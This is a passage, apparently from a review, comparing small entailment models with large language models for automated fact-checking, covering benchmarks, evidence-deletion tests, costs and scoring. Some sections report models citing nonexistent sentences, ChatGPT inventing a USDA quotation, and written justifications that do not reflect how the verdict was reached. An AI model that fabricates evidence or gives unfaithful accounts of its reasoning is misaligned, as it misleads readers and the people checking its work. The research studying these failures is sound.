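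Retraining fixed these errors but introduced another. The retrained Qwen accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two figures were close, which was enough for the altered claims but not for a claim with a threshold. Its accuracy on VitaminC's numerical pairs fell from 91 to 78 per cent. A model trained on both datasets reached about 98 per cent on each. These tests used evidence already selected for each claim, and the QuanTemp part excluded the *conflicting* claims, so 98 per cent is not comparable with the competition's 59.5.

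### Dates and change over time

The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. Schuster, Shah and colleagues use it to show why a verdict must depend on current evidence. A model that has learned from FEVER to associate phrases like "failed to" with false claims would tend to call it false in any year. That verdict would have been wrong before the final, and right afterwards only by coincidence.

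An entailment model can't detect that a Wikipedia page from June 2019 is out of date unless the system supplies the dates of both the page and the claim. Zerong and colleagues describe systems that extract events and their times from the claim and the evidence and place them on a shared timeline, or that discard evidence from outside the relevant period. These methods need dates, but many web pages don't show when someone last changed a figure.

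About 27 per cent of QuanTemp's English claims are mainly about time, so the competition's low scores partly reflect this problem but don't measure it separately. In the 2025 test of altered numbers, Aarnes and Setty didn't alter dates when they changed digits into words, so GPT-5's score of 86 per cent on that change doesn't show how well it compares dates.

### Negation and quotation

A model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. In MultiNLI, 133 of the 261 pairs where the overlap shortcut fails have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by looking for "not", but it then goes wrong when both texts are negative. For example, the symmetric test pairs the claim that Aristotle did not visit Athens with invented evidence that he "never visited the place", so the correct verdict is *supported*.

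News stories often quote people, and a model can mistake a report that someone said something for evidence that it is true. McCoy and colleagues tested pairs such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker". BERT correctly judged that the first sentence did not entail the second in 22 per cent of these pairs. When the first sentence was instead the statement with "probably" in front of it, BERT was correct in 8 per cent, so it would often have treated a hedged report as a confirmed one.

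Extra training partly reversed the mistake. When McCoy and colleagues added their other templates to BERT's training data but held back the ones with reporting verbs, its accuracy on "said that" rose to 98 per cent. On "remembered that", where the second statement does follow from the first, accuracy fell from 99 to 43 per cent, because the model now tended to reject the inference with either verb.

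BERT is an old model, and today's strongest models probably handle such short sentences much better. The recent tests by Aarnes and Setty change figures but not attributions. The minus sign in their table is the closest they come to testing negation, and a model could fail on "-4%" but still read "did not" correctly.

### Causes and implied meaning

QuanTemp includes the claim that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* directly inspired the title of Aerosmith's song "Walk This Way". Evidence that the film came out first is consistent with the claim, but the band could have found the phrase elsewhere. To support the claim, a source would have to describe how the band chose the title. QuanTemp classifies the claim as temporal and has no category for causal claims, so its results can't show how well newer models handle them.

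Training data can blur the distinction too. One sentence used to build VitaminC stated that spayed animals tend to gain weight, until an editor changed it to call the idea that spaying causes weight gain a superstition. An annotator then wrote the claim "Spayed animals gain weight", which was meant to agree with the old sentence and conflict with the new one. But the new sentence denies only that spaying is the cause, so spayed animals might still gain weight for some other reason, such as age.

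Claims can also imply more than they state, which makes them harder to compare with evidence. V, Setty and colleagues cite a post claiming that the "CDC quietly deletes 6,000 COVID vaccine deaths from its website", and describe the event behind it as a clerical correction. Evidence that the figure fell by 6,000 would support most of the sentence, but not the cover-up that "quietly deletes" suggests. A strong language model could probably spell out that suggestion if asked, but somebody still has to decide whether to check it.

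### The labels people disagree about

The label *not enough evidence* is hard to learn because it covers both irrelevant and inconclusive passages, so it has no typical content. Even the line between it and *refuted* is unclear, which is why McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction in their test. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but doesn't rule out that the actor did.

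Two annotators judged 50 health claims for Zerong and colleagues, and also judged 168 evidence sentences individually. They agreed on 58 per cent of the sentences when using six labels, which included partial support and partial refutation. Merging the partial labels with the full ones raised agreement to 74 per cent. Some disagreements came from hedges such as "could" and "give indications", and others from questions that require medical knowledge, such as whether evidence about colon cancer applies to a claim about colorectal cancer.

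Each annotator also differed from the dataset's own label on 12 of the 50 claims. All 24 differences involved *not enough evidence*, so neither annotator marked a supported claim as refuted or the reverse. In 13 cases the annotator saw a refutation where the dataset had *not enough evidence*. In three more, the annotator called the evidence irrelevant, which would not count as a difference in many datasets. If careful readers differ this much, some of a model's "errors" on such claims will be defensible, and a score near 100 per cent may only mean that the model has learned one group's conventions.

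The label *conflicting evidence* is harder to predict because it describes a whole set of passages, and no single passage need show the conflict. It is also fairly rare, applying to 664 of the 3,656 English test claims in the 2025 competition. The team with the best English score reached 96.2 in Arabic, where the only labels were *true* and *false*. The organisers think the missing label helped, but that can't be the full explanation because the next team in Arabic scored 63.5.

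Some systems confuse neutral and conflicting evidence by design. Hazarika, Devadiga and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, started from a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and treated its neutral label as the counterpart of *conflicting*. In MultiNLI, neutral means that a text neither entails nor contradicts a claim, whereas conflicting evidence may contain both strong support and strong refutation. Further training can teach the model the new meaning, but it must first override the old one.

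### When the model is right and the verdict is wrong

Several of these failures are faults in how people have set the task. One example is the test that replaces the number in a claim with hash signs. A claim with its number hidden doesn't contradict the evidence, so *not enough evidence* would be a sensible answer in a three-label system. Aarnes and Setty allowed only *true* and *false*, and counted *false* as correct. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 17 per cent on this change shows that it fills the gap with the figure in the evidence, which is a flaw in a fact-checker but hardly a failure of arithmetic.

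Entailment models also score poorly when the retrieved evidence doesn't justify the official label. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on "weakly supervised web search" to gather evidence. The label in such a dataset comes from a fact-checker who may have read documents that the search never found, so a model that judges the retrieved evidence correctly can still be marked wrong. Missing evidence explains only part of the poor scores on numerical claims, since the CheckThat! organisers report that even the best team fell well short of what the available evidence allowed.

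A fact-checking pipeline can accept a cherry-picked claim even when every component works as intended. Suppose a search on the tax claim returns the sentence about 8 million households and an average increase of $794, but misses the one about the other 114 million. Many readers would accept the claim on that evidence, and *supported* would be the correct output for an entailment model. Morgan Griffith's claim about emissions could also appear supported if the evidence stops in 2017. Zerong and colleagues mention one system with a component trained to detect cherry-picking and similar fallacies, which might flag that a claim about "families" rests on a figure for only some of them. The system would still need to find the number of families left out to show that the claim is misleading.

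## Small entailment models compared with large language models

Some developers still use entailment models to reach verdicts, although far more capable language models are available. They give three main reasons. An entailment model's verdict depends on evidence that a reader can inspect. The same claim and evidence always produce the same verdict. The model is cheap, and small enough to run on a newsroom's own computers, so journalists don't have to send unpublished material to an outside company. If these claims are right and the small model is about as accurate as a large one, a newsroom has good reason to prefer it.

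The main alternatives to a small entailment model are a language model used without retrieved evidence, a language model given retrieved evidence, and a classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. DeBERTa and similar models have a few hundred million parameters, but some newer verifiers that do the same job are language models with 1 to 8 billion, so the line between small and large is not sharp.

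### Verdicts without evidence

When a language model answers from memory, a reader can inspect only its explanation. The model can also do worse than giving the same verdict every time. On AVeriTeC's development claims, always answering "refuted" scores 61 per cent, but GPT-4o scored 53 per cent without evidence, and *ClaimCheck* reports 52 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Newer models do much better, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the test by Usmanova and colleagues, perhaps partly because they have memorised the fact-checks. Memory does not help with events after a model's training ended, which include most of the news.

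A classifier can also skip the model's answer and use its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, gave language models each training claim twice, once followed by the answer "true" and once by "false". They averaged the differences between the two sets of activations to get a direction v:

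v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ(true) − hᵢ(false))

The method calculates how far a new claim's activations h lie along v, and a small classifier uses that position to predict a verdict. The method needs only 200 labelled claims and one pass through the model, with no search.

Barcelos and colleagues tested eleven models on 100 claims from each of three datasets. Compared with simply asking the model, the method raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 57 to 79 per cent on one dataset and from 63 to 69 per cent on another, but lowered it from 70 to 68 per cent on AVeriTeC. With 100 claims per dataset, differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern makes sense because AVeriTeC's labels depend on evidence that a claim's wording doesn't contain.

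The larger gains may also come from the wording of the claims rather than an ability to tell true claims from false ones. Classifiers that see only the claim can predict many labels from its wording, and Barcelos and colleagues did not compare their method with one. They did find that a direction learned from one dataset worked on another, though less accurately, so it probably captures more than the phrasing of a single dataset.

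*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives better evidence that activations carry information about truth. It compares two ways of choosing training statements for language models, one using a classifier on the model's activations and the other using MiniCheck, a small verifier that judges whether a document supports a statement. When Mistral 7B wrote biographies, 77 per cent of its statements were correct with the classifier's selections and 70 per cent with MiniCheck's. But the classifier was trained on labels from MiniCheck, so it still needed an entailment model.

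Classifiers that judge a claim from a language model's activations take little compute and give repeatable results, but they offer no evidence to inspect. The activations for "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" were the same the day before she won as the day after, so any verdict based on them stayed the same even though the claim had become false. An editor could use these classifiers to decide which claims to check first, but not to decide whether the claims are true.

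### Taking the evidence away

Any system that retrieves evidence can show it beside the verdict. This lets a reader check the verdict, but it doesn't prove that the verdict depended on the evidence. One way to test that is to run the system again without the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four language models. Each model received a claim and a set of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences it had relied on. The researchers deleted the cited sentences and asked for a new verdict, repeating this for four rounds. The full text supported or refuted every claim. A model that relies only on the text should switch to *not enough evidence* once the evidence is gone, so its accuracy on the original labels should fall to zero.

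| Model, tested on FEVER | Accuracy with full text | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion are hard to interpret because keeping the verdict was often correct. The untrained models cited only 65 to 70 per cent of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so a second supporting sentence often remained. After four deletions, remaining evidence is a less likely explanation for an unchanged verdict, but GPT-4o mini and Llama still gave many of their original verdicts, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence or one that did not exist.

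Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The size of the problem varies a great deal between models and subjects. Even on FEVER, whose Wikipedia facts probably appear many times in a language model's training data, two of the four models lost at least 95 per cent of their accuracy by the final deletion. On scientific claims, GPT-4o mini kept 37 per cent of its accuracy after one deletion and 1 per cent after four.

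The proposed fix, REAL, trains a model on each claim twice, once with the full text, where the correct output is the usual verdict and its evidence, and once with the evidence deleted, where the correct output is *not enough evidence*. Annotators often miss valid evidence, and if it stayed in the text, the training would sometimes penalize a correct verdict. Three other language models therefore look for more evidence first, and the researchers also delete any sentence that at least two of them pick.

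Training with deletions almost eliminated the problem on FEVER, and most of the effect carried over to three other datasets. However, accuracy on climate claims was 75 per cent, compared with 84 after ordinary fine-tuning. The very poor result for ordinary fine-tuning in the table is less informative than it looks, because Deng and colleagues left out all claims labelled *not enough evidence*, so that version of Llama was never trained on an example of the answer the test required.

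They did not test entailment encoders such as BERT, but Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues had run a similar test on encoders four years earlier in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022). They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on fact-checking data, selected claims that all three models classified correctly, and then deleted a sentence or phrase from the evidence. For example, if the year of a film's release is deleted, the evidence can no longer refute a claim that gives the wrong year. Annotators decided whether the remaining evidence was sufficient.

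In 1,000 cases, all three encoders kept their verdicts after part of the evidence was deleted, but the annotators found the remaining evidence insufficient in 430 of them. The encoders did worst on claims that require combining several sentences. When a whole sentence was deleted from the evidence for these claims, 156 of 200 unchanged verdicts were no longer supported. Encoders trained on VitaminC, whose evidence changes from one example to the next, did better, with 49 of 200 unsupported, although only phrases were deleted there. In another 1,000 cases, all three encoders switched to *not enough evidence*, and the annotators agreed with 972 of those switches.

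These figures are not overall error rates, because Atanasova and colleagues deliberately collected 1,000 cases in which all three encoders kept their verdicts, 1,000 in which all three switched, and 1,000 in which they disagreed. The figures also can't be compared with the percentages for language models, because the deletions were different. But they do show that even a small entailment model can keep a verdict after losing the evidence for it, whether it relies on memory or on clues in the claim's wording.

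Training also helped here when Atanasova and colleagues added shortened evidence, labelled as insufficient, to the training data. BERT's macro-F1 on the deletion test for multi-sentence claims rose from 58 to 75, and its score on the ordinary test rose slightly. Both kinds of model can therefore learn to depend on the evidence, but a buyer should ask for deletion-test results before accepting that a particular product does.

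### Getting the same verdict twice

An encoder calculates its probabilities in a single pass with fixed weights, so the same claim and passage give the same result every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two runs can give different verdicts. Amatya and Setty call such inconsistency unacceptable in a fact-checking product, but they don't report how often it happens.

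The difference in predictability comes mostly from how people run the models. A developer can set a language model to choose the most probable word every time, and can keep a copy of an open model so that its weights never change. Customers of a commercial model depend on the company to keep offering the same version. A small model can be unpredictable too. The verifier in Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), *ThinknCheck*, has only 1 billion parameters but writes out its reasoning with random word choice, so its verdict on a borderline claim may change from run to run.

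The system's verdict on a claim can change even when the entailment model stays the same, because the search may return different pages later. An editor who needs to explain a verdict months later therefore has to store the retrieved passages as well as the model. Repeatability helps with such audits and with tracing faults, but a repeatable model that misreads a passage will misread it the same way every time.

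### A working system at Factiverse

The best evidence about cost comes from Factiverse's fact-checking software. It uses mmBERT-base, a multilingual encoder with 278 million parameters, to compare the claim with each retrieved passage. The encoder labels each comparison *supports*, *refutes* or *mixed*, and the system combines the labels into one verdict. Amatya and Setty trained the encoder on 46,619 examples from professional fact-checks and from experts who had corrected the product's output.

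They compared it with three language models on 8,400 pairs of claims and evidence, 300 in each of 28 languages.

| Model | Macro-F1, all languages | Macro-F1, English | Median time per pair | Cost per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiverse's mmBERT | 0.62 | 0.80 | 3.7 ms | $0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1,006 ms | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1,153 ms | $5.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 136 ms | $0.029 |

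Averaged across all languages, the small encoder mmBERT was about as accurate as the large models. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, but its lead over mmBERT was within the margin of error. mmBERT was well ahead in English, while the large models did much better in some other languages, including Hindi and Amharic.

The comparison favours the encoder in several ways. Its training and test examples both came from Factiverse, so it could learn how the company's experts use "mixed". The language models got a short instruction and one example, and had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. Amatya and Setty also work on the product they were testing. They have published the test data, so others can repeat the comparison, but they have not published the training data.

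Translated test data also limits the comparison. For the separate task of spotting claims worth checking, English sentences were translated into 114 languages with Google Translate, and translated text may be easier or harder than what people actually write. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on that task with a macro-F1 of 0.75, ahead of Factiverse's encoder at 0.73 and GPT-5.2 at 0.68. In the verdict test, Amatya and Setty describe only the English examples as untranslated, so some of the others may be translated too.

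The instruction given to the language models defines the *mixed* label as "mixed or inconclusive", so the label covers both conflicting and inconclusive evidence, which a fact-checker would treat differently.

The difference in cost is too large for any of this to explain. Suppose a newsroom monitors 1,000 claims a day and retrieves 40 passages for each. Judging every passage separately would cost about $0.32 a day with the encoder, $28 with GPT-5.2 and $216 with Claude Opus 4.6. Having a language model read all 40 passages in one request would cost considerably less. For a journalist checking a single claim, neither the price nor a one-second wait matters much.

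A system can also run in-house with an open language model instead of an encoder. ClaimCheck uses one, Qwen3-4B, and takes 79 seconds per claim on an RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card. That is too slow to monitor a live debate but much faster than a human check. ClaimCheck and Factiverse both send their search queries to Google, so an unpublished allegation can reach Google even when the verdict model runs locally.

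### Training a small verifier on synthetic data

MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is the small verifier that researchers most often use for comparison. It calculates the probability that a document supports a statement. It labels the statement *supported* if the probability is above 50 per cent and *unsupported* otherwise, so the output doesn't distinguish a statement that the document contradicts from one it never mentions.

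Human labels for this task are expensive, so much of MiniCheck's training data is synthetic. In one of the two recipes, a language model splits a claim into single facts, writes two sentences for each fact that establish it only when read together, and then writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim, but deleting one sentence from a pair leaves a nearly identical document that doesn't. A model trained on both versions can't tell them apart by matching words or recognising the claim, and it gets practice at noticing missing evidence. This should help in a deletion test, but neither Deng and colleagues nor Atanasova and colleagues included MiniCheck in theirs.

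The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck started from a general language model. According to Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, it was trained on about 35,000 examples, some from Adversarial NLI and the rest generated by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. MiniCheck may therefore have picked up any systematic mistakes in the generated examples.

### LLM-AggreFact and its faulty labels

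Researchers usually test such verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a statement. Many of the statements come from machine-written summaries and answers, so a good score is better evidence that a model can compare texts than that it can check politicians' claims.

Seo and colleagues suspected that some labels were wrong in a sample of 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. They used four large language models to label every example. Two of the researchers then examined each example where at least one model's label differed from the human label and that model's reasoning passed three automated checks. They read 344 examples, at about four minutes each, and found 117 wrong labels and 159 examples that reasonable people could label either way. Together these made up 16 per cent of the 1,749 examples.

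In one ambiguous example, the document called a football club "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils". Whether a reader would call the statement supported depends on whether they recognise both as names for Manchester United.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine verifiers. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Its macro-F1 rose from 73 to 81, while o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 73 to 85. MiniCheck scored highest on the ambiguous examples, so its earlier rank came partly from agreeing with debatable labels.

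The correction method gives large models some advantage. Researchers looked only at labels that conflicted with a language model's answer, so a wrong label that matched all four models' answers would have stayed. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other large models may make similar mistakes. They also warn that the 16 per cent applies to their filtered sample, not the full datasets.

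On the corrected examples, nearly every language model did better when the prompt included nine worked examples, and o1 reached 89. Many earlier comparisons had given the large models instructions but no worked examples, which made the specialised verifiers look stronger than they were.

### Verifiers that reason first

MiniCheck was weakest on claims that required several steps of reasoning. On Seo and colleagues' corrected examples from HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 75 and o1 scored 85. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, MiniCheck scored 59 and o1 scored 75.

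More suitable training data closed part of this gap. Seo and colleagues had a language model extract a fact from one Wikipedia article, ask a question about it, answer the question from another article and repeat these steps to build a chain of facts. The model then wrote claims that depended on all the facts. To make negative examples, they removed some of the articles or changed a detail. Adding these examples to the Adversarial NLI training data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 76 to 81 on HoVer and from 59 to 66 on CoverBench.

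Rao and colleagues built ThinknCheck by training Gemma 3 1B to write a short explanation before its verdict. For training data, they had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step reasoning for 30,400 examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set, and kept the 24,100 where its answer matched the human label. On the test set, ThinknCheck's balanced accuracy was 78.1 per cent, compared with 77.4 for MiniCheck 7B and 75.9 for GPT-4o. Gemma 3 1B trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5.

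ThinknCheck beat MiniCheck only narrowly, and it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own development set. The gain from reasoning is much larger, but the version without reasoning scored an oddly low 21.7 per cent on scientific claims, where random guessing would score 50. Answers in an unusable format, or some other problem unrelated to assessing the claims, may have lowered that score.

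MiniCheck's scores on scientific claims also differ widely between studies. Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 50, no better than chance, while Seo and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 90 on claims from the same dataset. Different measures and samples would not normally produce such a gap. Until someone explains it, ThinknCheck's lead of almost 15 points over MiniCheck on those claims deserves little weight.

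ThinknCheck remained weak at arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into pairs of true and false claims, and the model classified 52 per cent of the claims correctly. A version trained on some of these claims reached 61 per cent, which is still far too low for checking a budget speech.

### A large gap on seven labels

In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) found a large advantage for a small model. They used X-Fact, a set of 31,189 claims from fact-checking sites in 25 languages, with seven labels that range from *true* to *false* and include *complicated* and *other*. XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 57.7 per cent, while the best of three large language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters reached 16.9 per cent.

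Shcharbakova and colleagues trained the two groups of models differently. They adjusted all of XLM-R's weights, but for the language models they either put seven examples in the prompt or used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They point out that XLM-R still scored 51.4 when they trained only its final layer. This partly answers the objection that the training was unequal, but a classification layer with seven outputs is also simpler to train than a model that has to write the name of a label.

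A score of 16.9 is low enough to suggest a fault in the set-up, since choosing among the seven labels at random would score roughly 12. The language models' best result also came from a version that was given the claim without any evidence, so it is little guide to how well they compare texts. Shcharbakova and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out errors in how their software read the models' answers.

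XLM-R's score fell to 47.6 on claims from unfamiliar fact-checking sites and to 43.2 on claims in unfamiliar languages. Evidently it had learned, in part, how particular organisations use labels such as *mostly false*. That is useful if a newsroom wants verdicts in its own house style, but it is a different skill from judging evidence. The experiment gives no reason to expect a similar gap with a large modern model that gets clear definitions and good examples.

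### The case for large models

Defenders of large models can argue that entailment models, though cheaper, perform too narrow a task. Checking a news claim often means combining passages, calculating with their figures and working out what the speaker meant. A language model can process the emissions totals for 2007 and 2017 together and infer that emissions fell, which an encoder that judges one passage at a time can't do. It can also infer that the most recent year matters to Griffith's argument. An editor can change a language model's task by rewriting its instructions, whereas an encoder would need new training data.

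ClaimCheck supports this case, even though its language model has only 4 billion parameters. The model plans Google searches, summarises each page, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing and then gives a verdict. It gave the correct verdict for 76.4 per cent of AVeriTeC's development claims, using only pages dated before each claim. On a sample of 100 claims, accuracy was 75 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning at every stage and 54 per cent when it did not. Switching off the reasoning only for the final verdict lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

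A version with 32 billion parameters did no better on the sample, scoring 76 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 67 per cent with instructions written for Qwen. On this task, reasoning and instructions suited to the model mattered more than size. This weakens the case for the largest models, but even more so the case for encoders, because they do not produce written reasoning.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. The newest large models tested are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both had to answer with a single letter. A current model that was given worked examples and allowed to reason before answering would probably do better, especially on claims that need several passages. The size of the improvement is uncertain because some errors come from poor evidence or doubtful labels, which no verdict model can fix.

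Models do not always follow an instruction to rely on the text. Deng and colleagues told models to check the claim "strictly against the provided evidence", but some still kept verdicts after the evidence was removed. Large models may also be too ready to answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by Joren and colleagues in which large models answered questions when the supplied text was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

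A model that relies only on the retrieved text and ignores everything it learned in training also makes mistakes. It will accept a planted page, and it won't connect the Red Devils with Manchester United. Human fact-checkers use background knowledge all the time, but they can say when they do and look for a source. A useful system would report separately what the passages support and where they conflict with what the model learned in training.

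Large models are therefore better suited to difficult verdicts, and small ones to sorting large numbers of passages. Amatya and Setty suggest a system in which the encoder passes a claim to a language model when its confidence is low. This would save most of the cost if the confidence scores are well calibrated. If the encoder gave a wrong verdict on a cherry-picked claim with high confidence, the claim would not reach the language model.

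### What a written justification shows

Large language models can explain their verdicts in clear prose, while an entailment model gives only a passage and three probabilities. The explanation is helpful if it points to evidence that a reader can check, but it is less reliable as an account of how the system reached the verdict.

In some systems, the written justification can't show how the model reached its verdict. Factiverse's encoder predicts the verdict, then a separate language model summarises the selected passages to justify it. The second model has no access to the encoder's calculations. If the encoder predicted *refuted* because of the word "failed" in the claim, the summary would still present the best case for *refuted* that the passages allow.

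When one model writes both the reasoning and the verdict, the reasoning can influence the verdict, because the model produces each word from the words before it. ClaimCheck's performance dropped without reasoning, which suggests that this influence is common. But a model may also reach the same answer without reasoning. Seo and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter verifier was about equally accurate whether it reasoned first or answered directly, and they kept the reasoning because it helps people spot errors.

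A model's written explanation can also leave out a step its answer depends on. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four language models mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact. The models could point out that an item's price was missing when the problem only mentioned the item, but when the wording assumed an invented price, they often used it in the calculation without comment. With the assumed fact in the wording, they flagged it as unsupported 8 to 30 percentage points less often and committed to an answer 1.5 to 2.3 times as often.

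Madiraju notes that accepting a premise in the question can be a reasonable way to read it, and the problems were not news claims. The parallel with fact-checking is still close, because a claim usually contains the figure that needs checking. A model could use that figure in its reasoning and produce a calculation in which the only unsupported number is the one from the claim.

Readers can check whether a cited passage exists and whether it supports the claim. A tester has to change the passage and rerun the system to find out whether the verdict depended on it. If the passage says emissions fell by 12 per cent, the tester can delete that sentence or change "fell" to "rose". A system that returns the same verdict each time, with a new but equally fluent justification, was not relying on that sentence.

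## How the systems are scored and what the scores show

Few published results come from tests such as deleting a passage to see whether a verdict depended on it. Researchers usually compare a system's verdicts with the labels in a dataset and report a single number. The meaning of that number depends mainly on how common each label is and whether the scoring takes the evidence into account.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

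Accuracy, the share of claims that receive the right verdict, is misleading when one label dominates. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, 71.9 per cent of the claims are refuted, 22.2 per cent are supported, 4.2 per cent lack enough evidence and 1.7 per cent have conflicting evidence. A program that answers "refuted" every time would therefore be 71.9 per cent accurate.

Macro-F1 exposes such a program. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the system's uses of the label that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the claims with that label that the system found. The two combine into an F1 score, and macro-F1 is the plain average over all C labels:

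F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

macro-F1 = (sum of the F1 scores) / C

The program that always answers "refuted" has a precision of 0.719 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Its F1 on the other three labels is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.21. The effect is milder in real systems, but Usmanova and colleagues found that accuracy and macro-F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model.

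Only 17 of the 1,000 claims in the 2025 test set have conflicting evidence, yet they determine a quarter of the macro-F1 score, so a few lucky guesses can change a ranking.

### Why the evidence has to count

Neither measure depends on how a system reached its verdict. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced AVeriTeC, they asked ChatGPT for evidence as well as verdicts. One claim was that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535 per cent of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112 per cent of the vitamin A. ChatGPT answered "supported", which matched the label, but it quoted a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist and that gave a different figure for vitamin A from the one in the claim. The verdict would still count as correct in the accuracy score, although a newspaper that printed the evidence would be publishing a made-up quotation.

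FEVER's organisers had already dealt with this problem by counting a verdict of *supported* or *refuted* only if the system also returns a complete set of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. Claims labelled *not enough info* have no marked sentences, so only the label matters. A program can easily apply this rule because all the evidence comes from Wikipedia, and it only has to check whether the returned sentences match the marked ones. The rule is sometimes unfair because FEVER's annotators overlooked more than a quarter of the usable sentences.

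The AVeriTeC score extends the idea to the open web. A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its retrieved evidence passes a quality threshold. In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT had a higher macro-F1 than the organisers' own system, which searched the web (0.39 against 0.23), but a lower AVeriTeC score (0.10 against 0.15). ChatGPT's AVeriTeC score rose to 0.17 with a slightly looser threshold and fell to 0.06 with a slightly stricter one.

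### How annotators build an AVeriTeC item

The organisers judge retrieved evidence by comparing it with reference evidence. For the original dataset, Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 fact-checking articles and discarded 537 duplicates and 802 pages that were dead or behind a paywall. Annotators at Appen, a data-labelling company, then worked on the claims in up to five phases, and no annotator saw the same claim twice.

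In the first phase, an annotator extracted the main claim, added any missing context, and recorded the speaker, publisher, date and place. In the second, another annotator wrote the questions and answered them from the documents linked in the article, or from a date-limited search if those documents were not enough. Annotators could not use the article itself as evidence. In the third, a new annotator did the blind check of the verdict and wrote a justification. About a quarter of the claims failed this check and went through the second and third phases again.

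The finished items have 2.6 questions on average. To test reproducibility, a second set of annotators redid 100 of the claims, starting from the questions. Their verdicts agreed with the originals at a free-marginal kappa of 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four labels, that means the same verdict on about 71 per cent of the claims. A system with 71 per cent accuracy agrees with AVeriTeC's labels roughly as often as the second annotators did, and it is hard to say what a much higher accuracy would mean.

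The annotators were not journalists. To work on the 2025 test set, candidates had to choose the right verdict for more than half of their trial items, among other requirements, and eight of the nine candidates passed.

### Comparing evidence by its words

The first version of the AVeriTeC score compared evidence using METEOR, the measure of word overlap that CheckThat! also used for rewritten claims. A program calculated a METEOR score f for every combination of a retrieved question and answer (ŷ) with a reference question and answer (y). It then used a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to match them one to one so that the total was as high as possible, and divided by the number of reference items |Y|:

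u = (1 / |Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y)

The evidence passed if u was at least 0.25. Only a system's first ten questions and answers counted.

Two people can establish the same fact in different words or from different evidence. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might note that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries, and another that consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Both are reasonable steps towards a verdict, but they share few words. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the evidence from the two rounds of annotation, the average score was 0.22, so a typical human annotator's evidence would have scored too low to pass the test applied to the systems.

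The first competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), made the faults clearer. Some evidence scored highly because its wording resembled the reference evidence, even though its figures contradicted the reference. Submitting each question three times instead of once raised the baseline system's score by half a point. Participants also rated 278 samples of evidence for coverage, or how much of the reference evidence they contained. These ratings had almost no correlation with the automatic score (0.005).

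The winning team of 2024 scored 63 per cent and the baseline 11 per cent. These scores may be inflated, because the organisers discovered that the evidence collection contained the fact-checkers' own articles for some of the newer claims. The average score was 0.27 on the first 1,000 claims and 0.30 on the newer ones, and the third-placed team's score rose from 0.45 to 0.55. The newer claims differ in other ways, so these articles may not explain the whole rise. Human ratings put the teams in a similar order, which suggests that the ranking was more reliable than the evidence scores it was based on.

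### Comparing evidence by its facts

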